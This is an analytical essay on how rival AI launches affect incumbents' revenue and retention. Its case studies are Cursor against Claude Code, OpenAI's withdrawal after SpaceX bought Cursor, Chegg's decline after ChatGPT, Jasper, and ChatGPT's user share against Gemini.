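Business customers stay longer, at least with more expensive products. Kyle Poyar, who advises software startups on growth, and ChartMogul, which makes subscription analytics software, analysed about 3,500 companies. About 200 of them sold products built mainly on AI, to businesses, consumers or both. Poyar's *The AI churn wave* gives median retention for those with at least $250,000 of ARR in 2025. The last column shows the steady monthly loss that would produce each annual gross retention figure.

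| Price of the AI product | Gross revenue retention | Net revenue retention | Equivalent monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 a month | 23% | 32% | 11.5% |
| $50–249 a month | 45% | 61% | 6.4% |
| Over $250 a month | 70% | 85% | 2.9% |
| All AI companies | 40% | 48% | 7.4% |

In the top price band, AI companies retained revenue about as well as other business software companies. In the bottom band, they retained about 20 percentage points less than other software companies with similar prices. Poyar argues that many people who pay for a cheap AI product are still trying it out. Ordinary software companies can afford to offer a free version for months, but every AI request costs money, so AI companies ask for payment sooner. Some of the customers they record as churn would have left an older software company at the end of a free trial.

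Businesses that pay over $250 a month have usually thought about the purchase and connected the product to their other systems. A higher price wouldn't make casual users do the same, so raising prices wouldn't necessarily improve retention. The exact figures are also uncertain because the three bands cover only 200 companies in total.

Annual contracts raise the same problem. Poyar reports that median net retention is 10 to 20 percentage points higher for annual plans than for monthly ones. Some annual customers were more committed to begin with, and others may have wanted to leave but had to wait for renewal. If most contracts come up for renewal in January, the losses from a rival's launch could all come at once.

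Median gross retention at the AI companies rose from 27% in January 2025 to 40% in September. Poyar suspects that many casual users had left by then, leaving more serious customers. This would raise retention without making any individual customer more loyal. A company that stopped attracting new customers would see the same improvement for a while, because new customers are the most likely to leave.

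The retention gap between AI companies and other software companies depends on which software companies are used for comparison. ChartMogul found a median net retention of 82% for business software. Tunguz found 112% in 2025 across 25 public software companies, down from 125% in 2022. Both could be right, since public companies are larger and sell more to big customers. But comparing the AI companies' 48% with the public companies' 112% would mean comparing small startups with established corporations.

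Retention has been falling at other software companies too. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports that median gross retention at private business software companies, including some AI companies, fell from 88% to 84% in the latest annual survey by the research firm Benchmarkit. The threshold for the top quarter fell from 95% to 91%. Retention at these companies is still far higher than for cheap AI products.

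These surveys describe application companies better than model companies. Anthropic's net retention of about 900% comes from large businesses that pay by usage, and each sample probably included few companies like it.

### Using several products at once

Customers can multi-home, meaning they can try a second AI company's product without leaving the first. For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users of chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about their use, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 52.9% had used at least three.

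The survey is a poor guide to the general public because the researchers recruited mainly through Reddit communities about AI and technology, and about 80% of the respondents used AI daily or almost daily. Someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude in month three would count as using more than one assistant, and so would a ChatGPT user who tried Gemini once. About half of the ChatGPT users were on the free plan, which means many of the people who used more than one assistant were not paying more than one company.

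Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, but using two products doesn't show that either would be easy to give up. A person may keep ChatGPT because it holds years of conversations and use Claude only for programming. In the survey, Claude users who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, which suggests that some may be looking for a replacement. However, this finding rests on 45 people, and there was no clear pattern for ChatGPT or Gemini.

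Business payments are better evidence because they leave out free accounts. Kharazian (2026), lead economist at the payments company Ramp, found that 16% of businesses on its platform paid both OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026, up from 8% a year earlier. He gives two possible explanations. Different teams may prefer different models, in which case the overlap could last. Or businesses may be testing a second supplier before choosing one, in which case one of the two companies will eventually lose the customer.

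By May the overlap seemed to have grown. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 34.4% of businesses were using Anthropic and 32.3% OpenAI, and 52% of those that used either one used both. If these figures describe the same businesses, then out of every 100:

- about 23 used both
- about 12 used Anthropic but not OpenAI
- about 9 used OpenAI but not Anthropic.

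About two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were also OpenAI's customers. Ramp reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI supplier. That would be about 15 in every 100 businesses, but only 12 in every 100 used Anthropic without OpenAI, so at least a fifth of the businesses that had switched must also have been using OpenAI. Some had presumably moved their main work to Anthropic and kept a smaller OpenAI subscription.

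On OpenRouter, too, customers who use several models usually have a favourite. Borri and colleagues found that 60% of accounts had used at least two models, but the median account sent 93% of its tokens to just one. They also report that 70% of accounts used at least two "providers". That term probably includes the cloud companies that host the models, because if it meant only developers, the share couldn't be higher than the 60% that used at least two models. The 60% is therefore the safer figure, but it is still an upper limit on the share of accounts that used rival companies' products, because it also counts accounts that only moved from one Claude version to the next.

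### Keeping the customer and losing the spending

Suppose a bank spends $100,000 a month on AI, all with one supplier. A rival launches a better model, and a year later the bank spends 80% of its AI budget on the rival's products. It keeps the old supplier for a few systems it doesn't want to rebuild. The old supplier's customer retention and activity retention are both 100%. Its revenue retention depends on how much the bank's total AI spending has grown.

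| Bank's total monthly AI spending a year later | Paid to the old supplier | Revenue retention |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $20,000 | 20% |
| $400,000 | $80,000 | 80% |
| $600,000 | $120,000 | 120% |

The rival is equally successful in every row. In the last row, the old supplier could report healthy growth from an existing customer that had moved four-fifths of its spending elsewhere. If the bank's AI budget then stopped growing, further switching would reduce the supplier's revenue. Because business spending on AI is growing so quickly, many suppliers could be in the position of the middle or bottom row without knowing it.

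Counting accounts can also hide low use. Okta, whose software manages employees' logins, reports that Anthropic had just under half as many business accounts as Microsoft 365 but less than a tenth as many monthly active users. A company with 5,000 employees counts as one account whether all of them use Claude or only its 30 programmers do.

A price rise can also reduce revenue more than it reduces the number of users. Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% would keep their plan, 22% would move to a cheaper one, 20% would switch to a competitor and 15% would stop using AI tools. If the cheaper plan were the free one, OpenAI would keep about 65% of these people as users and 54% of the revenue it earned from the group, even with the higher price. People often say they will leave and then don't, so the real losses would probably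 be smaller.

Falling prices can reduce revenue even if no customers leave. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the average price its customers paid per million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by late summer. At the lower price, a customer would have to use about 1.7 times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Spending on AI was falling at the time, and Ramp cites engineers' August holidays and price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic as two reasons.

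If a bank's payments to an AI supplier fall by 40%, the supplier would struggle to tell from its own bills whether the bank had moved work to a rival or was doing the same work at a lower price. The supplier's token counts would help, since they would fall only if work had moved. But they wouldn't show whether a rival was winning all of the bank's new work. A payments company that handled the bank's bills from both suppliers could see that.

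## When the supplier becomes the competitor: Cursor and Claude Code

Cursor's code editor relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models when Anthropic released its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. By the end of that year, Claude Code had overtaken Cursor in revenue. Cursor's revenue run rate still grew from about $100 million in January 2025 to an estimated $4 billion in May 2026, and SpaceX bought the company that summer for $60 billion.

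### How a supplier can undercut its own customer

Suppose a model company spends $10 a month running the models that one programmer uses. It sells the tokens to an application company for $20, and the application company charges the programmer $25. The application company makes $5 and the model company makes $10.

The model company then launches its own coding tool at $22. It makes $12 from each programmer who switches, $2 more than it made by selling the tokens. If the application company matches the price, its gross profit per customer falls from $5 to $2. It loses money on every customer if it charges less than $20, while the model company covers its costs at any price above $10.

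If the model company charges $18, it makes $8 from a programmer who would have brought in $10 through the application company. A price that low therefore makes sense mainly for winning programmers who use other companies' models, or for keeping those whom the application company might soon move to another model. Cursor's users could choose between models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, so Anthropic had reason to sell to them directly.

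A supplier can also see from its billing how fast an application company's usage is growing, so it can wait for someone else to prove that a market exists. It can raise the token price, end the contract, or develop its model together with the "harness", the software that gives the model files and runs its commands. In *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), IDC expects the market to move towards this kind of integration. Tunguz argues that winning in coding agents takes computing power, models and distribution. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all three, whereas Cursor had only distribution.

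Suppliers can depend on their customers too. 鲍's *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of Cursor that draws on other outlets' reporting, cites one employee's estimate that Cursor once supplied 40–50% of Anthropic's revenue. This is hard to believe as a share of total revenue, because Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and 40% of that would have been four times Cursor's own run rate.

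Cursor's revenue for the year to January 2026 was about $770 million. Even if it spent $1.20 serving customers for every dollar of revenue and paid all of that to Anthropic, the payments would have been only about a fifth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The employee may have meant a narrower category, such as developers' purchases of Claude for coding. Cursor was still a very large customer, and Anthropic took a real risk by competing with it.

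### Cursor's growth before and after the launch

Four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology founded Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, in 2022. They built their editor on VS Code, Microsoft's open-source editor, and released it in March 2023. In the table, the run rates up to February 2026 come from Sulat's *Cursor just hit $2 billion ARR in 26 months*, and the May figure is an estimate from Sacra's *Cursor*. Each growth rate is the monthly average since the previous row.

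| Date | Cursor's run rate | Monthly growth | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $1m | – | – |
| October 2024 | $48m | 47% | – |
| January 2025 | $100m | 28% | Anthropic releases Claude Code in February |
| April 2025 | $300m | 44% | – |
| June 2025 | $500m | 29% | Cursor changes its pricing |
| November 2025 | $1bn | 15% | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 |
| February 2026 | $2bn | 26% | Claude Code reaches $2.5bn |
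| May 2026 | $4bn | 26% | Cursor releases Composer 2.5, its own model |

These run rates look credible. Estimating the months between them gives revenue of roughly $690 million for the year to January 2026, a little less than the $770 million that 鲍 reports.

Before the launch, Anthropic executives had privately assured Cursor's managers that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major commercial product. Whether or not they believed this, it proved wrong. Asplund says in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* that Claude Code passed Cursor in late 2025. Claude Code's run rate went from nothing to $2.5 billion in about a year, while Cursor's took 26 months to grow from $1 million to $2 billion.

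Cursor's share of the two products' combined revenue therefore fell from 100% just before the launch to 44% in February 2026, while Cursor's own revenue run rate rose twentyfold.

Revenue also makes the two companies look closer than they were. Cursor had to pay model companies, including Anthropic, for much of what it sold, so Anthropic earned money from both products. When a programmer moved from Cursor to Claude Code, Cursor lost the whole subscription, but Anthropic gained only the programmer's new payments minus what Cursor had been paying it for that programmer's use.

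Competition from Claude Code doesn't by itself explain Cursor's growth rates. Cursor grew most slowly between June and November 2025, when Claude Code was catching up, but it had also upset many users in June by changing its $20 plan. According to Simplify, a jobs site that profiles employers, the plan switched from a set number of requests to $20 of model use at the model companies' prices, enough for about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Some users ran out after a few prompts and received unexpected charges. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, apologised for the poor communication and offered refunds.

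Cursor's growth then sped up between November and February. Yet The Information reports that companies moved to Claude Code "en masse" around the turn of the year, often at the expense of Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. The most likely explanation is that coding agents had become much more useful, partly because of Opus 4.5, and that this increased demand for both products. Cursor could sell its users the same Claude models that made Claude Code attractive.

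### Individual developers left more often than companies

In late February 2026, developers were posting on social media about cancelling Cursor. One post said that an entire engineering team at Valon had just stopped using it, and predicted that Cursor's revenue could fall as fast as it had risen. A few days later, *Cursor hits $2 billion in annual revenue as run rate doubles* (Çelebi, 2026) reported, citing a Bloomberg source, that the run rate had doubled in three months.

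The posts and the revenue figure are compatible. The source said that some individual developers had switched to Claude Code because it was cheaper for them, but that fewer of the high-spending corporate customers had left. Corporate buyers by then supplied about 60% of Cursor's revenue. Posts are also more likely to show individuals leaving than companies expanding, because companies usually don't announce that they have added programmers to a contract.

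Based on the corporate share, companies were paying about $1.2 billion a year in February and individuals $800 million. By June, business customers were paying $2.6 billion, according to company data obtained by Reuters and cited in Republic World's *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Anysphere In $60 Billion Deal*. If total revenue was $4 billion, individuals were paying about $1.4 billion. Their spending therefore seems to have grown by around three-quarters since February, despite the cancellations. The comparison is rough, because the $4 billion is an estimate and the sources may define business customers differently.

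Large companies have practical reasons to stay with Cursor. Many block new development tools until their security staff have approved them, so a team that wants to switch may have to wait for a review. Cursor had also added features these companies ask for, including logs of what users and agents have done. But each rival only has to be approved once. A company that took months to approve Claude Code could then use both products, and outsiders wouldn't see how it divided the work between them.

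Cursor may even have gained from losing some of its individual users. According to Sacra and devtake's summary of a TechCrunch report, in April 2026 it was making a gross profit on large companies and a loss on individual developers. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and uses $30 worth of models, a cancellation lowers Cursor's annual run rate by $240 but saves $360 a year in model costs. The heaviest users cost the most to serve at a flat price and had the strongest reason to look for a cheaper tool, so many of those who left may have been among the least profitable.

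But Cursor has often won corporate customers through individual programmers who liked the editor and persuaded their employers to buy it. If such programmers now learn on Claude Code instead, Cursor may lose corporate sales a year or two later.

### Cursor builds its own models

On 5 January 2026, Truell called an urgent all-staff meeting and told employees that Cursor had to build its own AI models. He told them to cancel every non-essential meeting and be ready to move between teams. Cursor's revenue was growing faster than almost any software company's had, but its competitive position had become an urgent concern. Cursor's managers also knew that Anthropic had cut off Windsurf, a smaller rival with a similar editor.

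Cursor had already released its first coding model, Composer, in about October 2025, based on the timing in *SpaceX x Cursor*, an analyst note for PitchBook (Granda, 2026). It built later versions on Kimi, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Amplifying, Cursor says that more than 85% of the work behind Composer 2.5 was its own.

Composer 2 costs $0.50 per million tokens sent and $2.50 per million received, an eighth of the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. The models aren't equally capable, but many requests don't need the best one. If Cursor sends routine edits to Composer and only difficult tasks to Claude, it can keep its customers and pay Anthropic much less.

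This seems to have helped its margins. Asplund puts Cursor's gross margin at about –20%, meaning each dollar of revenue cost $1.20 to serve. In a separate profile of the company, Sacra says Cursor was making a slight gross profit by April 2026, and credits Composer and greater use of cheaper models. So the negative figure probably describes an earlier period. On $4 billion of annual revenue, moving from –20% to zero would save $800 million a year.

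Using its own model gives Cursor some protection from a supplier's prices, but less from other competitors, because any company can start from the same version of Kimi. But Cursor trained Composer on its record of how developers use its editor, including which suggested changes they accept, and rivals don't have that data. Training much larger models would still require far more computing power than Cursor owned.

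### The sale to SpaceX

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, announced a partnership with Cursor on 21 April. SpaceX would either buy Cursor for $60 billion later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' joint work. In its share prospectus, SpaceX later described the $10 billion as a $1.5 billion fee and $8.5 billion of free computing.

Cursor wanted computing power, and SpaceX wanted a coding product that could compete with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Granda read the deal as an admission that xAI's models had fallen well behind. He put the price at 30 times Cursor's run rate, based on February's $2 billion figure. By the time SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June, the estimated run rate had doubled, which lowered the multiple to 15.

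Collapsing revenue does not seem to have forced Cursor to sell. 鲍 describes repeated difficulties raising money, but investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025 and in April were discussing investing at least $2 billion more at a $50 billion valuation. Its managers could reasonably have worried that revenue alone would not pay for models as good as Anthropic's.

The price is weak evidence that Cursor's revenue would last. SpaceX was also buying developer data, engineers and a way to sell its Grok models, all of which could be valuable even if many current customers left. It also agreed to pay entirely in its own shares, which investors valued very highly in the days after its stock market debut. The number of shares depended on SpaceX's average share price over the seven trading days before the sale closed (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*).

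The sale closed on 14 August. Cursor (2026) told customers that SpaceX's computing power would let it offer more capable models at lower cost and pointed to Grok 4.6, released two days earlier, as an early result. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor had offered Grok 4.5, which it built with SpaceX's AI division, since July.

### OpenAI withdraws its models

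Two weeks after the sale, another supplier, OpenAI, announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would wind down its contract with Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the shutoff date and said it would not provide any future models in the meantime, including Astra, which was about to be released. The sale had given Cursor more computing power, but it also allowed OpenAI to cancel, because the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to do so after a change of owner.

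OpenAI said it withdrew access to its models because it could not trust SpaceX to follow its terms. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, the company broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also had a competing product, Codex. IDC argues that the withdrawal strengthens Codex and turns access to models into a competitive weapon.

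The decision was expensive for OpenAI. Cursor was one of its five largest customers at the start of the year, and by the spring OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $1 billion in annualised revenue, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI ends a Cursor partnership it valued at more than $1B* (2026), which summarises reporting by WIRED. Giving up that revenue suggests that OpenAI's distrust was genuine, but it may also have expected Codex to win back some of it.

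Truell responded that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic. Thibault Sottiaux, a product head at OpenAI, replied that the number of tokens doesn't measure revenue. Their figures could both be right. If Cursor was paying OpenAI $1 billion a year and spending about $4 billion in total to serve customers, OpenAI accounted for a quarter of the cost. For 5% of the tokens to make up a quarter of the cost, each OpenAI token would have to cost about six times as much as the average token from other models. That is plausible if Composer handled most of the rest. Cursor may also have moved work away from OpenAI between the spring and September.

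Either way, a limited amount of existing work was at risk, and Cursor had 76 days to move it. Developers can also keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own OpenAI accounts. They then pay OpenAI directly, which reduces both Cursor's revenue and its costs.

The greater danger to Cursor is losing its ability to work with whichever model is best, which is why many people chose it. In April, Granda called this ability Cursor's strongest moat and warned that SpaceX's ownership would probably end it by pushing customers towards Grok. OpenAI's withdrawal also weakened it. A company that wants Astra and Claude in one managed product now has a reason to look elsewhere, even if it made very little use of OpenAI's older models.

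There don't seem to be any public figures for how many customers left after 12 November. It is also too early for annual contracts to show much of the effect.

### Cursor inside SpaceX's accounts

SpaceX's first quarterly results after the purchase don't show whether Cursor's revenue has held up, because SpaceX gave no separate figure for it. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports that revenue in the company's AI segment rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third. The segment combines Cursor with Grok, the social network X, and computing power leased to Anthropic and Google.

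SpaceX owned Cursor for the last 48 days of the quarter. At the May run rate of $4 billion, Cursor would have contributed about $530 million, or 7% of the segment's revenue. If its revenue had halved since May, it would have contributed about $260 million less, a difference nobody could detect in a total that beat analysts' forecasts by more than $1 billion.

The leases are much larger. Asplund lists contracts worth $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic and $920 million a month from Google, or about $6.5 billion a quarter once both are fully running. Most of the segment's growth therefore probably came from leases rather than coding tools.

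Anthropic's contract is worth $15 billion a year to SpaceX, nearly four times Cursor's last estimated run rate. Anthropic now rents part of its computing from the owner of a competing product, much as Cursor bought models from the maker of Claude Code. SpaceX could in principle try to help Cursor by putting pressure on Anthropic, but it would be risking the larger business for the smaller one. Both leases can be terminated, so Anthropic could leave if it found enough capacity elsewhere.

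Cursor had forecast a run rate above $6 billion by the end of 2026, and some investors hoped for $7 billion. Its run rate was $4 billion in May, so another two months of growth at 26% a month would have taken it past its own forecast. There seems to be no public estimate after May that shows whether this happened.

### What Cursor might have earned without Claude Code

Cursor's revenue rose, but it might have risen faster without Claude Code. In February 2026, Claude Code had a run rate of $2.5 billion and Cursor had one of $2 billion. If half of Claude Code's revenue would otherwise have gone to Cursor, Cursor's run rate would have been $3.25 billion. If all of it would have gone to Cursor, the run rate would have been $4.5 billion, and Claude Code would have cost Cursor more than half of its potential revenue.

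Without Claude Code, Cursor could also have earned less than $2 billion. Claude Code helped persuade companies to hand whole tasks to agents, which use far more tokens than suggestions for the next line of code. Some of those companies presumably then bought agents from Cursor as well. The competition also pushed Cursor to build cheaper models sooner, so Claude Code may have improved Cursor's margins even if it lowered Cursor's revenue.

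How Cursor would have done without Claude Code depends on what Anthropic would have done instead. If Anthropic had still released Opus 4.5, Cursor would have been one of the main ways to use a much better coding model. If Anthropic had stayed out of coding entirely, Cursor would have lost both its rival and one of its best suppliers. OpenAI might also have entered the market anyway, since it too could sell directly to programmers.

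My best guess is that Claude Code slowed Cursor's growth substantially, but public data isn't enough to estimate reliably by how much. Cursor could make a better estimate from its own records. Some customers' security teams approved Claude Code months before others did, so Cursor could compare growth in spending on its product at similar companies that had and hadn't yet approved Claude Code. If spending grew equally fast in both groups, most of Claude Code's revenue was probably new to the market. If it grew more slowly at companies that had approved Claude Code, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much revenue Cursor was losing.

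### Windsurf and GitHub Copilot

According to Beam AI, a software vendor, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access to Claude in June 2025, during takeover talks. Windsurf, a smaller company than Cursor, got less than five days' notice. Cursor had about fifteen times as long to prepare for OpenAI's withdrawal, and had its own models by then.

The next month, Windsurf had ARR of $82 million. Google hired its chief executive and some of its researchers and paid about $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its technology. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Windsurf stopped being an independent competitor within weeks of losing access to Claude, but the takeover talks had begun before the cut-off, so Anthropic is not to blame for the whole outcome.

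Windsurf's revenue may have survived better than the company did. Cognition's ARR reached $492 million by April 2026, but that includes revenue from Devin. Without figures for customers who were using Windsurf in June 2025, we can't tell whether they stayed, moved to Devin or left.

GitHub Copilot lost ground for different reasons. It made AI code completion popular in 2021 and had ARR of $400 million in November 2024, about six times Cursor's. Microsoft sells it alongside GitHub's tools for storing, testing and reviewing code, and many companies prefer it because their security staff have already approved GitHub. Both should make Copilot hard to replace.

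The Information found that businesses nevertheless moved work to Claude Code around the start of 2026. There is no comparable revenue figure for Copilot after that shift, so its revenue may have fallen, stayed flat or kept rising. Copilot's case suggests that an established seller with a large customer base can lose its position even when it doesn't depend on a hostile supplier. Access to Claude was only part of Cursor's problem. Agents, a new kind of product that completes a task from start to finish, had also become more useful than the editors both companies were known for.

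### Claude Code against Codex

Claude Code soon faced a strong competitor in OpenAI's Codex, which reached a run rate of $1 billion in January 2026, a month before Claude Code reached $2.5 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI both build the models behind their tools, so neither can cut off the other's supply or charge it a reseller's price. This makes their competition a better test than Cursor's case of what happens when only the product's quality and price change.

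During 2026, OpenAI made Codex much stronger, open models from China improved, and Anthropic's move to usage-based pricing sharply raised many customers' costs. The Information reports that many large companies still stayed with Claude Code while looking for ways to spend less.

Cursor's corporate customers mostly stayed too, so Claude Code's customers are not clearly more loyal. They may also be sending much of their new work to Codex, but we can't tell from Anthropic's total revenue because it includes too much else.

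The latest public run rates seem to be $2.5 billion for Claude Code alone, from February, and $1 billion for Codex, from January. Codex could have closed much of the gap since then without reducing Claude Code's revenue.

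## What other rival launches did to revenue and share prices

Chegg sells homework help to university students by subscription. Its revenue was $767 million in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and will probably be about $200 million in 2026. Cursor's revenue, by contrast, kept rising after Claude Code overtook it.

Other incumbents supposedly hurt by a rival's launch have fared very differently. ChatGPT's share of chatbot users has fallen since Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, but its number of users has grown. Thomson Reuters' shares dropped within days of Anthropic releasing a legal plug-in for Claude, before many customers could have cancelled.

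### Chegg lost little revenue in the first year

Chegg looked healthy when ChatGPT appeared. It had 8.2 million subscribers in 2022, and its adjusted EBITDA was a third of its revenue. Total revenue fell 1% that year, mainly because it was giving up its textbook business. Revenue from its online services grew 10%, although about six percentage points of that growth came from buying the language-learning company Busuu.

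| Year | Revenue | Change | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $776m | – | – |
| 2022 | $767m | –1% | OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November |
| 2023 | $716m | –7% | – |
| 2024 | $618m | –14% | Google expands its AI answers in August |
| 2025 | $377m | –39% | Chegg announces about 640 job cuts |
| 2026 | about $200m | about –47% | – |

The figures up to 2025 come from edgar.tools' *CHEGG, INC*, a summary of the company's accounts. The 2026 figure is an estimate. Second-quarter revenue was $51.9 million, according to StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026). EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026) gives $46.5 million for the third quarter and the forecast in its title for the fourth. If first-quarter revenue was between the second quarter's and the $72.7 million that Chegg (2026) reported for the last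 quarter of 2025, the year's total will be $190–210 million.

Chegg's revenue fell 7% in 2023, which is easy to blame on the economy, and came in only 4–6% below the $745–760 million the company had forecast that February. Three years later, about three-quarters of the revenue had gone. This is a good reason to be careful with the reassuring results in other markets, where the rival product is often less than a year old.

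The delay makes sense given Chegg's customers. Students graduate, so a study service has to replace many of its subscribers every year. If current students stay while fewer new ones sign up, revenue falls slowly at first. ChatGPT was also a weaker competitor in 2022, when it was much worse at university maths and science than it later became.

### How much of Chegg's loss ChatGPT caused

Falling enrolment is the most obvious alternative explanation. Chegg told investors in February 2023 that American higher education had lost nearly 1.5 million students during the pandemic, and that the remaining students were taking fewer classes. Chegg lost many subscribers as a result in early 2022. But the problem was easing by the time ChatGPT appeared. Chegg had 8% more subscribers in the last quarter of 2022 than a year earlier, and enrolment can't plausibly explain a 39% fall in revenue three years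 later.

Google is a more likely cause of Chegg's decline. Many students found Chegg by typing a homework question into Google. In August 2024, Google broadly rolled out AI Overviews, which put an AI-written answer above the search results, so students could get an answer without visiting Chegg. Chegg's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for 2025, attributes most of that year's $224 million fall in academic subscription revenue to reduced traffic.

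Traffic figures can't separate Google's effect from ChatGPT's, because a student who asks ChatGPT doesn't search for Chegg either. Chegg also has a reason to emphasise Google's part, because it sued Google over AI Overviews in February 2025. Revenue fell 14% in 2024 and 39% in the first full year after Google's rollout, which suggests that ChatGPT alone was doing less damage than the two combined. But students were also adopting chatbots quickly in that period, so the whole difference shouldn't be attributed to Google.

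Chegg's accounts allow a rough check on whether bad management or a weak economy explains its results, because the company has a second business, Skilling, which teaches languages and workplace skills.

| Change in revenue from a year earlier | Academic Services | Skilling |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | –43% | –7% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | –50% | –6% |

If company-wide problems reduced revenue in every business by as much as Skilling's fell, something specific to homework help would explain the other 36 percentage points of its decline in 2025 and 44 in the latest quarter. The comparison is imperfect because Skilling sells partly to employers and AI may have hurt it too. But the gap is large enough that free AI answers, from whichever company, are very likely the main cause of Chegg's decline.

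### Chegg used AI too

Chegg was already using GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in its writing products before ChatGPT existed. It later built its own models for academic subjects, added models from the leading AI companies, and drew on the more than 100 million pieces of learning material it owned.

None of this stopped the fall, probably because Chegg's new AI features improved a paid product just as students were getting something close enough for free. Students who only need to finish an assignment may not want to pay a monthly subscription for a better answer.

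Chegg's gross profit fell 61% between 2022 and 2025, more than the 51% fall in revenue, because some costs of running the service don't shrink with the number of subscribers. Gross margin dropped from 71% in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and Chegg forecasts 46–48% for the last quarter of 2026. This left Chegg with less money to spend on competing with ChatGPT as its need to do so grew. By the end of 2025 it had 595 employees, after two rounds of cuts that removed more than half of its workforce.

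### Jasper is a weaker example than its reputation suggests

Jasper sold software that wrote marketing text such as advertisements and blog posts. It relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-3, much as Cursor later relied on Claude. Jasper reportedly had revenue of about $45 million in 2021 and expected about $75 million in 2022. Investors valued it at $1.5 billion in October 2022. Six weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which could write similar text for free.

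Jasper laid off staff in July 2023 and replaced its chief executive that September. The Information reported at the time that growth had slowed and that the company had cut its internal valuation of its shares. Jasper then concentrated on marketing departments at larger companies, which want text that follows a house style and software that fits their approval process. ChatGPT was a weaker substitute for Jasper in those departments than it was for a freelancer who needed a blog post.

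Jasper's growth slowed and its valuation fell after ChatGPT launched, but this doesn't show that its revenue fell, even though people often cite it as a company that ChatGPT destroyed. Jasper is private and doesn't publish audited accounts, so outsiders can't track how much its 2022 customers were still paying a year or two later. Investors had become less generous since 2021, and several similar startups were selling text from the same OpenAI models, both of which may also have contributed to Jasper's troubles. The timing and the close overlap between the products make ChatGPT a likely cause of the slowdown, but the size of its effect is unknown.

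### ChatGPT lost share to Gemini while gaining users

ChatGPT later became the incumbent itself. OpenAI announced 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and Google released Gemini 3 a few weeks later. Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's best model on many benchmarks, and Google could offer it to people who already used its search engine, email and phones.

Hale (2026) reported that by June 2026 ChatGPT's market share had fallen below 50% for the first time, though it still had more than a billion monthly users. Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) gives more detailed estimates from the app research firm Sensor Tower.

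| Assistant | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | 245 million | 10.3% |

Dividing ChatGPT's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion, and the other two rows give nearly the same figure. So the shares seem to come from adding up every assistant's users, which double-counts people who use both ChatGPT and Gemini. ChatGPT's share can therefore fall even if no users leave. If it has 1.1 billion users and its rivals have 1 billion between them, its share is 52%. If 270 million of ChatGPT's users then also try Gemini, its share drops to 46%.

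ChatGPT looks much stronger when measured by sessions. The research firm Graphite estimates that ChatGPT had more than 81% of all sessions on the websites and apps of six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Both estimates could be right if people open ChatGPT several times a day and other assistants only occasionally. Graphite's count of website and app visits probably also misses people who use Gemini inside other Google products, where a bundled product should do well.

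Graphite's numbers also show that ChatGPT's usage grew. The six chatbots had about 76 billion sessions in September 2026, up 37% in a year, which implies about 55 billion in September 2025. ChatGPT alone had 61 billion in September 2026, about 10% more than all six combined had a year earlier. Since its rivals had some of those earlier sessions, ChatGPT's own usage must have grown by even more over a year that included the launch of Gemini 3.

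Growth seems to have sped up since. By early November, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's summary of figures that OpenAI's Adam Fry gave to the newsletter Big Technology. That total was 200 million higher than two months earlier and 50% higher than just before Gemini 3. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) still ranked ChatGPT first in December, with Gemini and Claude gaining quickly and Grok's growth largely stalled.

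There doesn't seem to be a public series of figures for ChatGPT's consumer subscriptions before and after November 2025. OpenAI's total revenue has grown quickly, but it includes sales to developers and businesses. With users growing this fast, subscription revenue seems unlikely to have fallen, though some of the best-paying customers may have moved to Gemini or Claude and been replaced by people on the free plan.

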